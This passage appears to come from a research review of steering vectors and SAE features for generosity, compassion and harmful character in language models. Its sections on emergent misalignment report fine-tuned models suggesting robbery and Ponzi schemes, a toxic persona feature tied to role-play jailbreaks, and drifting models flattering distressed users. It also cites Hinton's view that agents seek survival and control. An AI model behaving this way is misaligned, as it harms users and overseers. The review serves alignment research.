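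Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness in the model may rely on something like deliberation. A simpler explanation is that some of the "reasoning" features promote numbers. Many of the reasoning questions have numerical answers and few of the intuitive ones do, so a feature that promotes numbers would tend to get the "reasoning" label, and it would also affect a game whose answer is a number. The reasoning features also lie mostly in later layers, closer to the output, where a change is less likely to fade before the model answers.

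### Features for amounts and features for feelings

The team sorted the features by looking for keywords among the ten tokens that each feature makes most likely. Words such as "split", "half" and "50" counted as a fairness strategy, words such as "zero", "nothing" and "minimal" as a self-interested strategy, and words such as "guilt" or "happy" as sentiment. For example, one feature in layer 23 promotes "split" and "50", and one in layer 28 promotes "zero" and "0".

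Patching the strategy features changed giving substantially, while patching the sentiment features had almost no effect. The model therefore probably doesn't share because of a representation of guilt or sympathy, at least in this game. Because most of the sentiment features are negative, the team suggest that the model's representations may have more to do with avoiding guilt than with enjoying giving. That is hard to believe when changing those features barely affected giving.

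The keyword method is crude. One match among ten tokens is enough to label a feature, and a feature that matches both lists is labelled as strategy, so some strategy features may also involve sentiment. A feature for the stranger's needs might match neither list.

### Other games, arithmetic and risk

The patching experiments used prompts that assigned the model a character. To test the features without an assigned character, the team combined the differences in the labelled features' activations into a steering vector and applied it while the model played with the neutral prompt. Adding the vector made the model more likely to give exactly half, and subtracting it made the model more likely to give nothing.

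They then used the same vector in other games. In the Trust Game, the model decides how much of $100 to send to another player. The money triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. The vector also raised offers in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. It also raised contributions in the Public Goods Game, where each dollar contributed pays each of the four players 50 cents.

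This is good evidence that the features have effects beyond the Dictator Game, but people can be generous in these games for selfish reasons. A high offer in the Ultimatum Game is less likely to be rejected, and a player who sends money in the Trust Game may get more back.

The vector might just make certain numbers more likely. To check, the team tried it on three short arithmetic puzzles, and it made almost no difference. In one, the model has to work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The puzzles are a weak control because each has a correct answer ($1 in this case), which the model may be confident about. A question about dividing $100 has no correct answer, so the model's response should be easier to influence.

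Two other tasks make a better control because neither involves another person, although the team did not present them as one. In one, the model divides $100 between a safe asset and a risky one, and in the other, between money today and a larger sum in a year. Zhang and colleagues say the steering results are consistent with evidence that people's preferences in different economic domains are related, which implies that the vector changed these choices too.

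If so, the vector is not selective, since there is no obvious reason for a representation of regard for others to affect saving or investing. It may also include features for risk, patience or splitting $100 evenly. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) also used SAE features to steer risk-taking in a lottery game, and found that behaviour changed more smoothly than with prompts. Comparing the lottery features with those found in the Dictator Game would show how much they overlap.

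### A disposition or a rule?

The features could be part of a disposition to consider others' interests across many situations. Or they could represent answers, such as "half" and "zero", that the model selects when a prompt assigns it a role.

The results from other games are evidence for a disposition, and so is the finding that steering works when the prompt assigns no character. But steering towards generosity made the model give half, even though a generous player could give $70 or $100. The features with the largest known effects also promote words for amounts. Even the Trust Game result is ambiguous, because a vector that makes "half" more likely would raise the amount sent to nearly 50% whether or not that helped the other player.

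*Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) found a similar pattern of giving either half or nothing in the same model. Both players started with $20. The prompt varied the dictator's age and gender, whether the players would meet afterwards, and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it. In the 571 of 1,000 trials where the model correctly worked out what each player would end up with, it gave half in 65% and nothing in the rest.

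The odds of giving were 2.9 times as high when the model could only give as when it could also take, and 2.3 times as high when the players would meet. Age and gender had no significant effect. Inside the model, switching between the "give" and "take" prompts also had by far the strongest influence on the direction that separated giving half from giving nothing. Because the model always gave half or nothing, depending on how the experimenter described the game, it seems to be choosing between two standard answers more than weighing the stranger's welfare.

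Ma also tried to steer how much the character's gender mattered, using 1,891 combinations of layer and strength. Gender had a significant effect in 320 of them (17%), and women gave more often in 315 of those, even when the steering was away from "female". The size of the effect had almost no correlation with the strength of the steering. These results look much like what would happen if steering did nothing. Women gave slightly more often in the unsteered trials, though not significantly. If that difference is real, roughly a fifth of repeated experiments would find it significant without any steering.

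Models can follow different rules for dividing money when a prompt assigns them. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models played characters who chose between two ways of dividing money. Characters who valued efficiency usually chose the larger total, those who disliked inequality chose the smaller gap, and selfish ones took the most for themselves. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) found that the models of the time always followed an instruction to prefer equality or self-interest but did poorly when told to be altruistic. Those models are now very old, but the result shows that a model can follow instructions to prefer equality or self-interest without reliably following one to be altruistic.

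The models don't favour an equal split in every fairness problem, either. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a harder problem in which only one way of allocating the goods left everyone equally well off. About a third of people chose it, but GPT-4o did so in only one of 100 answers, and the other models, which tended to favour efficiency, never did. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), most of the models tested were more likely than people to call a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share, and less likely if somebody would. Giving half may therefore be a habit limited to simple sums of money.

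### A vector from moral dilemmas

If generosity in games comes from a broader disposition, a vector made without any games should also increase it. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made one from 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping colleagues. They told another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, to answer each dilemma altruistically or unaltruistically, and built the vector from the difference between its average activations under the two instructions.

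Without steering, the model gave an average of $15 out of $100 in the Dictator Game. Adding the vector raised the average to as much as $55. Some answers must therefore have gone beyond an equal split, so a rule of giving half can't fully explain the results. This is the best evidence so far that something broader than a fairness rule can affect giving. But the vector came from instructions to play a role, so it could represent "answer as an altruistic person would".

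Subtracting a little of the vector made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting a larger amount made it offer more in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. If they are right, the features from the "generous" and "selfish" prompts may be a mixture of the two.

Steering also changed the model's words more than its choices in some games. In one, the model had cost another player $100 and could pay compensation. The strongest steering tripled the altruism ratings another AI model gave the model's answers, but raised the payment by only half. A separate vector for forgiveness made the model talk about rebuilding trust while sending less money to a player who had betrayed it. *MetaSteer* (2026), however, suggests that methods that steer text well also tend to give better control over choices in games.

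Sun and Zhang also made a vector for expecting other players to be altruistic. It changed the model's predictions about others more than the vector for the model's own altruism did, so the two are at least partly separate. Trust Game results are hard to interpret without this distinction, because a player may send more money out of concern for the other person or because they expect to get it back.

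### When "Cooperate" becomes "Circle"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested whether cooperation in a game depends on what the cooperative choice is called. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by defecting, yet three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when prompted to choose immediately.

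When the researchers renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square", those models cooperated only 36 to 52% of the time. The payoffs were the same, so a model that cooperated out of regard for the other player should have kept cooperating. In six new dilemmas with the neutral names, cooperation ranged from 0 to 39%.

The smaller Llama-3-8B usually defected, but changing its activation along one direction at a single layer could move its probability of cooperating from 0 to 92.5%. The model's middle layers leaned towards defecting, its later layers shifted sharply towards cooperating, and its last layer partly reversed that shift. With the neutral names, the late shift towards cooperating disappeared.

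The direction looks even less like a cooperative disposition in the Stag Hunt. In this game, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but a player who doubts the other can hunt a hare alone. Pushing towards "Cooperate" made the model more likely to choose the hare, which is the uncooperative choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos rightly point out that the direction must therefore represent more than the word "Defect". When they repeated the procedure for finding the direction on new prompts, they got a different direction, which had little effect on the choice when they set its value in the same way.

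### An experiment to separate the explanations

The same renaming would be a good test of the features that Zhang and colleagues found. The model could choose between options called Circle and Square, each with a stated payment to the stranger, so that it never has to write "50" or "0". The amounts should also vary so that giving half, making the outcome equal and helping the most are different choices. The table shows what adding the steering vector should do under each explanation.

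| Situation | Features for "half" | Features for equal outcomes | Regard for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar given becomes $4 for the stranger | Moves towards giving $50 | Moves towards giving $20 | Probably gives more than in the ordinary game |
| The stranger needs $80 for medicine | Moves towards giving $50 | Moves towards giving $50 | Moves towards giving $80 |
| The player divides $100 between two savings accounts of their own | Moves towards $50 in each | No change | No change |

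In the first situation, giving $20 leaves the player and the stranger with $80 each, because the stranger receives four times what the player gives. Zhang and colleagues have run a version of this game and report that steering made the model's choices more prosocial. But they give no averages, and an increase alone can't distinguish between the explanations.

The medicine and savings questions are the most informative. If steering made the model give the $80 that the stranger needs but didn't change its answer to the savings question, a rule of giving half would no longer plausibly explain the result. The researchers should also look for features without assigning a character, by comparing prompts about a stranger who needs the money with prompts about one who doesn't. If this comparison found the same features, and removing them made the model ignore the stranger's need, the case for a disposition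 would be much stronger.

### Concern for animals

The recipients in these games are nearly always anonymous adults, so the results provide little evidence about whether models would treat other recipients the same way. Animals are a useful test because training a model to be considerate towards people may not make it considerate towards animals. Two studies changed models' concern for animals by training the models on new text, but neither looked for the internal features responsible.

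In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a Llama model of the same size on about 2,500 artificial documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison was uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the questions and answers. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the two models scored about the same.

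The documents never mentioned compassion for humans, yet the model also became more compassionate towards people than one trained on documents about urban density. That difference survived some further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh take this as evidence that training strengthened a general representation of compassion. Training could instead have taught the model to mention welfare whenever it gives advice, since the documents repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" in many contexts. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could find and remove a direction for compassion towards animals, then check whether the model became less helpful to people in need.

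A related study suggests that models may learn a stance more readily than sympathy. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) compared ten features of writing about animal welfare and found that concrete sensory description in the training text made a small model less inclined to favour animals. Brazilek and Dunn advise writers to state a position instead of neutrally describing a scene.

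Models' stated attitudes toward animals can also differ from their choices. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), most models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals on a questionnaire than the average person did. But when they had to choose whom to save, they favoured one human over many animals more consistently than people did. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier tests of concern for animals scored only text, so they can't show whether a model would act on that concern when it can use tools, for example to book a trip.

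## Is there a general direction for benign or harmful character?

Researchers studying generosity and compassion look for something that makes a model more considerate, while others have started from models that turned hostile. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

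*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material had this effect. The model therefore seems to have learned more than a bad programming habit. Perhaps it learned what kind of assistant hands over unsafe code without a warning. If so, one broad character trait might influence both helpful and hostile behaviour, which would be the closest equivalent in a model to the switch between care and attack in mice.

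### The features behind emergent misalignment

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect was not limited to training on code, since bad advice on health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects also produced it. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed in much the same way, so the effect can't just be a loss of safety training.

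The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features and compared the features' activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and identified the ten that most strongly influenced misalignment.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts meant to get round a model's safety rules by giving it a character to play. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, often in the style of a comic-book villain, and lowering it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activity also separated the misaligned models from the others without error.

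This is strong evidence of recruitment and sufficiency, and good evidence of necessity. The feature can also change before behaviour does. Its activity rose when only 5% of training examples were bad, but the team's tests found no misalignment until the share was much higher.

When the team fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, its misalignment almost vanished after about 120 examples (the paper also gives a figure of 200). Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so reducing general misalignment doesn't necessarily reduce insecure coding to the same degree.

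The models in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also seemed to recover after a few good examples, but most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in the length of the training answers. Wang and colleagues' result may have another cause, but the number of examples needed is still a doubtful measure of how deep the change went.

### How researchers turn "evil" into a direction

In *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study from research at Anthropic, Runjin Chen and colleagues started from a description of a trait instead of a misbehaving model. *Steering at the Source* (2026) extracts the same kind of vectors and defines evil as seeking to harm and manipulate people "out of malice and hatred" and taking satisfaction in their pain.

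*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers ask a model the same questions twice, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, first instructing it to be evil and then to be harmless. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that make no sense or don't fit the instruction. As with the directions for compassion and empathy, the evil vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

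Researchers can then measure how far fine-tuning moves a model along the vector. As an invented example, suppose a model's average position is 1 before fine-tuning and 4 afterwards. The training data have moved it 3 units towards "evil", even if none of the examples mentions hatred. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad shifts of this kind. The vectors can also help researchers find the training examples responsible.

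The evil direction forms long before a model becomes an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed a small open model, OLMo-3, through training and could extract a working evil vector after 0.22% of its training on general text. This is unsurprising, since human writing contains many evil characters. Vectors extracted that early could still steer the finished assistant. Later training on comparisons between better and worse replies weakened the vector's effect but did not remove the direction.

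Even this deliberately extreme trait has several parts. The team sorted the evil answers by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm from wounded pride, harm for an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and ideals were rare throughout, while harm for pleasure became more common early in training. In the team's wallet example, the evil reply is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet, which shows greed and indifference to the neighbour more than hatred.

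### What lies at each end of the Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped a model's possible characters without first sorting them into good and evil. They had three open models play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

In all three models, one end of this direction had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant, and the other had roles such as bard, ghost and trickster. The models' ordinary behaviour lay close to the first end. The team therefore defined an Assistant axis by subtracting the average across roles from the average for the default Assistant. In one of the models, Qwen, traits at the Assistant end included "transparent" and "grounded", while traits at the other end included "enigmatic" and "dramatic".

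The opposite of the Assistant is therefore closer to a stage performer than to a villain. In one experiment, Qwen played a role for one turn and then received a harmful request. It complied more often the further it had moved from the Assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, and only the demon role made harmful replies especially likely. Moving along the axis lets a model take on another character, and its behaviour then depends partly on which one.

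A model can also move along the axis without being told to play a role. The team simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model as the user. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness.

Some of the resulting replies were affectionate and dangerous. When a user began to cut off other people, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". Llama's replies encouraged another user who wanted to leave the world behind. When the team replayed the conversations and stopped the activations from falling below a typical Assistant value, Qwen's replies gently encouraged contact with other people and Llama's identified the signs of serious distress. These are selected examples, but they resemble the sycophantic replies that the "loving" vector produced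 in Claude, which also sounded devoted to the user while failing to protect them.

Later work supports the axis but complicates the account of drift. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used Chen and colleagues' method to make an Assistant vector that closely matched the published axis (a similarity of 0.83 out of 1). Vectors made in languages with little training text resembled the English one less (0.71) than vectors made in widely used languages did (0.92).

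*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found that some drifted substantially during long coding sessions, although coding had kept Lu and colleagues' models steady. The *ContextEcho* sessions were much longer than Lu and colleagues', with tests of up to 1,500 steps. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they presented themselves, so it isn't evidence that they became less concerned for others.

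### One harmful direction or several?

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found some of the best evidence for a shared mechanism. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much each head moved the original model towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

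The researchers next replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned replies | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies remained coherent, so the heads seem to contribute specifically to the misalignment. But the test used only nine prompts, and all three copies started from the same model and were trained on bad advice.

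The direction found depends on the kind of training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) compared directions from models trained on advice with directions from models trained on insecure code. In one model, the medical and financial directions had a similarity of 0.77, but the medical and code directions had almost none (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model lowered misaligned replies from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the code direction instead raised them to 15.3%. Both the low similarity and this increase are evidence against a single direction for harmful character.

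Li and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning makes a model adopt a villainous character in every context. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data. Fine-tuned models gave their most harmful answers to the prompts closest to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern like this.

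This does not rule out Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature, which was active in models trained on code as well as on advice, because two overall changes can point in different directions and still share one component. Wang and colleagues also found that different features produced different misbehaviour. Raising the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas raising a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles.

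Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, separated antisocial tendencies in a large Llama model. They compared answers given as a manipulator with answers given as a kind person, then chose three features that were more active for the manipulator: manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. Increasing all three together made the model choose exploitation and aggression more often in invented situations, but did not make it more likely to deceive.

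The features also had different effects when raised one at a time. For example, the manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression, while the feature for acting without consequences increased aggression. Berg and Lulla describe the features as reinforcing one another, but their separate effects on the main behaviour score add up to 0.85, slightly more than the effect of 0.77 from raising them together. The features look more like separate contributors than parts of one unit.

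### A harmless model can be indifferent

Many virgin male mice ignore pups, and a model can be similarly indifferent. If a user with chest pain asks for a note to their boss, a model could write a polite note and say nothing about the pain. Wang and colleagues count a reply as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts, so they probably wouldn't count the note as misaligned.

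A vector made by contrasting evil with harmlessness has a related weakness. Suppose a model represents care and malice separately, and the evil character scores 0 for care and 8 for malice. If the "harmless" character is a kind assistant who scores 6 for care and 0 for malice, subtracting the harmless character's scores from the evil character's gives (−6, 8). Dividing by its length, 10, gives the direction (−0.6, 0.8).

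An indifferent clerk with no care or malice scores 0 along this direction. A loving mother who wants revenge on the driver who injured her child also scores 0 if she has 6 units of care and 4.5 of malice, because −0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 0. If the researchers had used the clerk as their harmless character, the direction would have been (0, 1), which measures malice alone.

A harmful-character direction could therefore measure malice, a lack of care or role-play as a villain. Comparing different replies to the user with chest pain would help distinguish these.

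| Reply to the user with chest pain | If it measures lack of care | If it measures malice | If it measures playing a villain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the note and urges them to call an ambulance | Low | Low | Low |
| Writes the note and ignores the pain | High | Low | Low |
| Calmly advises a hard run, intending harm | High | High | Low |
| Threatens them like a pantomime pirate, then urges them to call an ambulance | Low | Low | High |

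The toxic persona feature looks most like playing a villain, given the quotations that activate it and the comic style it produces. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. But subtly wrong advice tended to activate a different feature, associated with playing down the importance of things. Playing down a danger may reflect carelessness more than villainy. Given its definition, the evil vector should capture mainly malice, although the greedy reply about the wallet shows that it can include indifference too.

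Berg and Lulla's questionnaires come closer to separating care from malice. On a scale from 1 to 5, raising the three antisocial features increased callousness from 1.77 to 3.73 but lowered caring only from 5.00 to 4.00. The model's ability to recognise emotions fell slightly, from 3.92 to 3.50. Lowering the features didn't make the model clearly kinder. Caring was already at the top of the scale, and callousness rose from 1.77 to 2.10. In moral dilemmas where harm would achieve little, the model endorsed harm 40% of the time, up from 20%.

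These are the model's self-descriptions, which can be misleading. When Berg and Lulla steered with features chosen because their labels sounded antisocial, such as "narcissistic", the model described itself as darker but made no darker choices. Still, the results don't support the idea that care remains once malice is removed.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that narrow training on ethical examples reduced harmful replies even in categories missing from the training data. This is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, but it doesn't establish that the model became more caring, because a more cautious model would also give fewer harmful replies. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes training that is closer to teaching care, since it rewards beneficial traits directly, and also reports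 improvement across many domains. To show that concern for others had spread, researchers would need to count the dangers a model points out without being asked, as well as the harm it avoids.

A model can also cause little harm without having a stable benign disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), training on text about well-behaved AI systems initially made models less misaligned, but they still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

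### Has anyone found two opposed components?

In mice, separate groups of cells control care and attack, and the two groups inhibit each other. To find something similar in a model, researchers would have to measure a care component and a malice component separately, then show that raising either one lowers the other. Finding a single direction that runs from kindness to cruelty would not be enough.

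Lu and colleagues found a possible direction for benign or harmful character in Qwen. The third most important difference between its roles ran from caregiver, counsellor and healer to hacker, spy and saboteur. They tentatively labelled it "empathetic" to "blunt", and did not find the same contrast in the other two models. The two ends are opposite values of one measurement, so the result can't show that one component inhibits another.

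Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues' *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports something more like two opposed groups of features, though for role-play and not for care. The researchers studied SAE features in a small Gemma model as it acted as the Assistant, played four characters and wrote stories. Lowering 11 of the 92 features that make text more vivid and literary brought out the Assistant's manner. Lowering 4 of the 15 features that bring out the Assistant made the text more literary, but this effect was less clear.

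The team measured changes in the text and in the model's position between the Assistant and its characters. Those changes show that the two groups have opposing effects, but not that either directly inhibits the other. One feature that makes the model comfort the user was active in at least 99.5% of conversations, whether the model was the Assistant, a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog. Comforting people evidently does not depend on staying in the Assistant's character. None of the four characters was a villain, so it would be useful to test whether the feature becomes inactive when the model plays one.

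Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested separate directions for benevolent and malevolent motives. They asked a Gemma model to rate a fictional doctor's possible motives for reporting a colleague's fraud, including concern for others and intent to harm. If the two motives inhibited each other, pushing the model towards intent to harm should have lowered its ratings of concern. Instead, those ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.78 points above people's ratings on a six-point scale.

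Pushing the model away from concern and towards self-interest had a larger effect, raising the gap to 1.15 points. Steering may simply have made the model give higher ratings in general. The experiment also tested how the model judges someone else, which may have little to do with how it treats a user.

None of these studies found care and malice components that inhibit each other. Berg and Lulla's model would be a good one to test, because their comparison of characters also identified prosocial features, which they did not steer. Researchers could amplify the antisocial features and record whether the prosocial ones become less active, then try the reverse. If neither group affected the other, both could be highly active at once, or both could be weak, leaving the model indifferent.

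## Can care emerge in artificial agents or be built in as a separate part?

Language models learned whatever regard they have for users from text and from judgements of their replies. Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to build care into AI systems deliberately, and he argued for this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

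Hinton expects any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. In response, he wants AI to have "maternal instincts" towards people, rather than for people to try to dominate it. His reason is that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

An AI that could rewrite itself might delete the instinct. Hinton thinks most AI mothers would keep it because they wouldn't want people to die. That makes sense for an agent that already cares, since it can foresee what would happen to people if it stopped. But it doesn't explain how to produce the care in the first place, and "most" allows for exceptions. When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really" and added that people have to make AI care about them more than it cares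 about itself, according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026).

Parental care in animals is an imperfect model for the care Hinton wants from AI. Fatherhood changes a male mouse's behaviour only until the pups are weaned, and hunger can make some females aggressive towards pups. The care Hinton proposes would have to last, take priority over the AI's other goals, and extend to billions of people who aren't its offspring.

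### Does care need a body?

The philosopher Paul Thagard considers the proposal implausible. According to TechCentral.ie, his reason is that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms.

The animal evidence supports that premise. Mouse mothers without prolactin receptors in the MPOA abandon their pups, so the chemistry matters a great deal in mice. This doesn't show that only this chemistry can produce care. An artificial heart pumps blood without muscle, because pumping depends on what the parts do, not what they are made of.

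One can also describe prolactin's function without naming the molecule. In mouse mothers, it seems to make certain cells respond to pups when those cells would otherwise stay inactive. In an artificial agent, a stored number that stays high for months and amplifies its response to someone in need could serve a similar function.

Some things do depend on their material; a simulated stomach, for example, digests no food. If care consists partly of feeling warmth towards a child, a machine that did everything a mother does might still not care, and Thagard's objection would stand. The objection is much weaker if care is only an other-regarding disposition, which needn't involve feelings.

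Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes critics who agree with Thagard but think the problem goes beyond biochemistry. They also object that simulated emotion is strategic. This objection is more serious for safety, because a system that shows concern when doing so benefits it may stop when the benefit ends. But the objection is about function, so experiments can address it, for example by checking whether an agent still helps someone who can do nothing in return.

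Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, link care to having a body, but they define the body by function. An agent is vulnerable if events in its world can damage its ability to sense, decide or act, and mortal if it can enter a state from which it can't recover. A simulated agent can meet both definitions. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such an agent does best over a long life by keeping many options open. It often has more options when other agents survive, so it may come to protect those agents too.

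Care of this kind lasts only as long as the other agent is useful. A newborn can do very little for its mother, and people might have little to offer a far more capable AI. The argument seems to explain cooperation between equals better than it explains parenting.

### Making a partner's hunger count

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man tested whether agents that look after themselves will also look after others. They extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Their agents are homeostatic, meaning that each one learns to keep an internal variable, its energy, in a healthy range.

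The simplest experiment is modelled on one in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and its partner does not. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at every step high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low. The possessor can eat the food, which sets its own energy to high, or pass it, which sets its partner's to high.

The possessor's drive, D, measures how far it is from its preferred state, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

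reward = β(D before − D after)

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. The drive is the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is. Yoshida and Man set the desirability of high energy at 0.95 and that of low energy at 0.05, which gives drives of about 0.05 and 3.00. In the uncoupled version, D contains only the possessor's own drive. In the coupled version, it also contains the partner's:

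D = D_possessor + w × D_partner

The weight w is 0.5, so the partner's hunger counts half as much as the possessor's own.

Suppose the possessor's energy is high, the partner's is low, and β is 1. If the possessor eats the food, neither agent's state changes. If it passes the food, the partner's drive falls by 2.94, but the possessor's own drive has a 10% chance of rising by 2.94, an average increase of 0.29.

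| Expected reward for one step | Eat | Pass the food |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 0 | −0.29 |
| Coupled, w = 0.5 | 0 | 1.47 − 0.29 = 1.18 |

An uncoupled possessor therefore has no reason to share, even if it can clearly see that its partner is hungry. A coupled possessor does better by sharing in this situation whenever w is above 0.1.

If both agents are low on energy, eating yields 2.94 and passing yields 1.47, so on this step the coupled possessor would feed itself first. It would put its partner first only if w were above 1. Requiring w to be above 1 is one way to make precise Hinton's demand that AI care about people more than about itself.

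Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor, which were either coupled to the partner or not, and either able to observe its energy or not. Uncoupled possessors rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the partner's energy. Coupled possessors kept both agents alive for long periods. Those that couldn't observe the partner's energy passed food very often, apparently giving it more than it needed. Those that could observe it were more selective, passing food when the partner's energy was low.

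As expected, agents share when sharing is rewarding, but observation alone doesn't lead them to share. An agent can have all the information it needs to help and still not help. Finding a representation of the user's distress in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the model cares.

The same pattern appeared in two environments where agents move around. In one, an agent whose energy falls too far can't move until its partner feeds it, and an accident can leave either agent in that state. Either agent may therefore need the other's help, but the uncoupled agents still didn't learn to give it. This counts against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough to produce care, although the test is weak because it used simple agents in a small world, and the argument is about long lives in an open-ended world.

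The earlier simulation gave the possessor the partner's true energy level. In the 2025 experiments, the possessor had to infer it from an outward expression, a list of five numbers that each agent's internal state produces automatically. It learned to read these expressions by practising on its own. In the environment where the possessor carries food along a line of five positions, it kept both agents alive for about 2,150 steps on average with coupling alone, and for 2,600 to 2,800 when it also used the partner's expression as information. With information alone, it kept them alive for only about 300 to 370 steps.

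This method works because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way. A person and an AI system don't, so an AI that read people by analogy with itself could be badly wrong about what they need. The possessor's drive would also fall just as much if the possessor could change the partner's expression without feeding it, for example by covering its face.

The coupling is a separate term in the reward, so setting w to zero before training removes only the coupling. But the reward affects the network that chooses the actions only through training, so changing w afterwards would have no effect until the network learned again. Yoshida and Man did not look for separate units inside the trained networks that respond to the partner's needs.

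### Neurons that respond to either player's distress

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked inside small networks that play a game called Frog and Toad for something similar to mirror neurons. These are brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and some researchers think they contribute to empathy.

The two players move along a scrolling track, which advances only if both keep moving. Rough ground uses up energy, and a player that runs out is stuck until it catches a fly or gets help. The network plays Frog and chooses whether to hop, jump, leap or help. It learned from about six million game states, which a program had labelled with roughly the best action for each.

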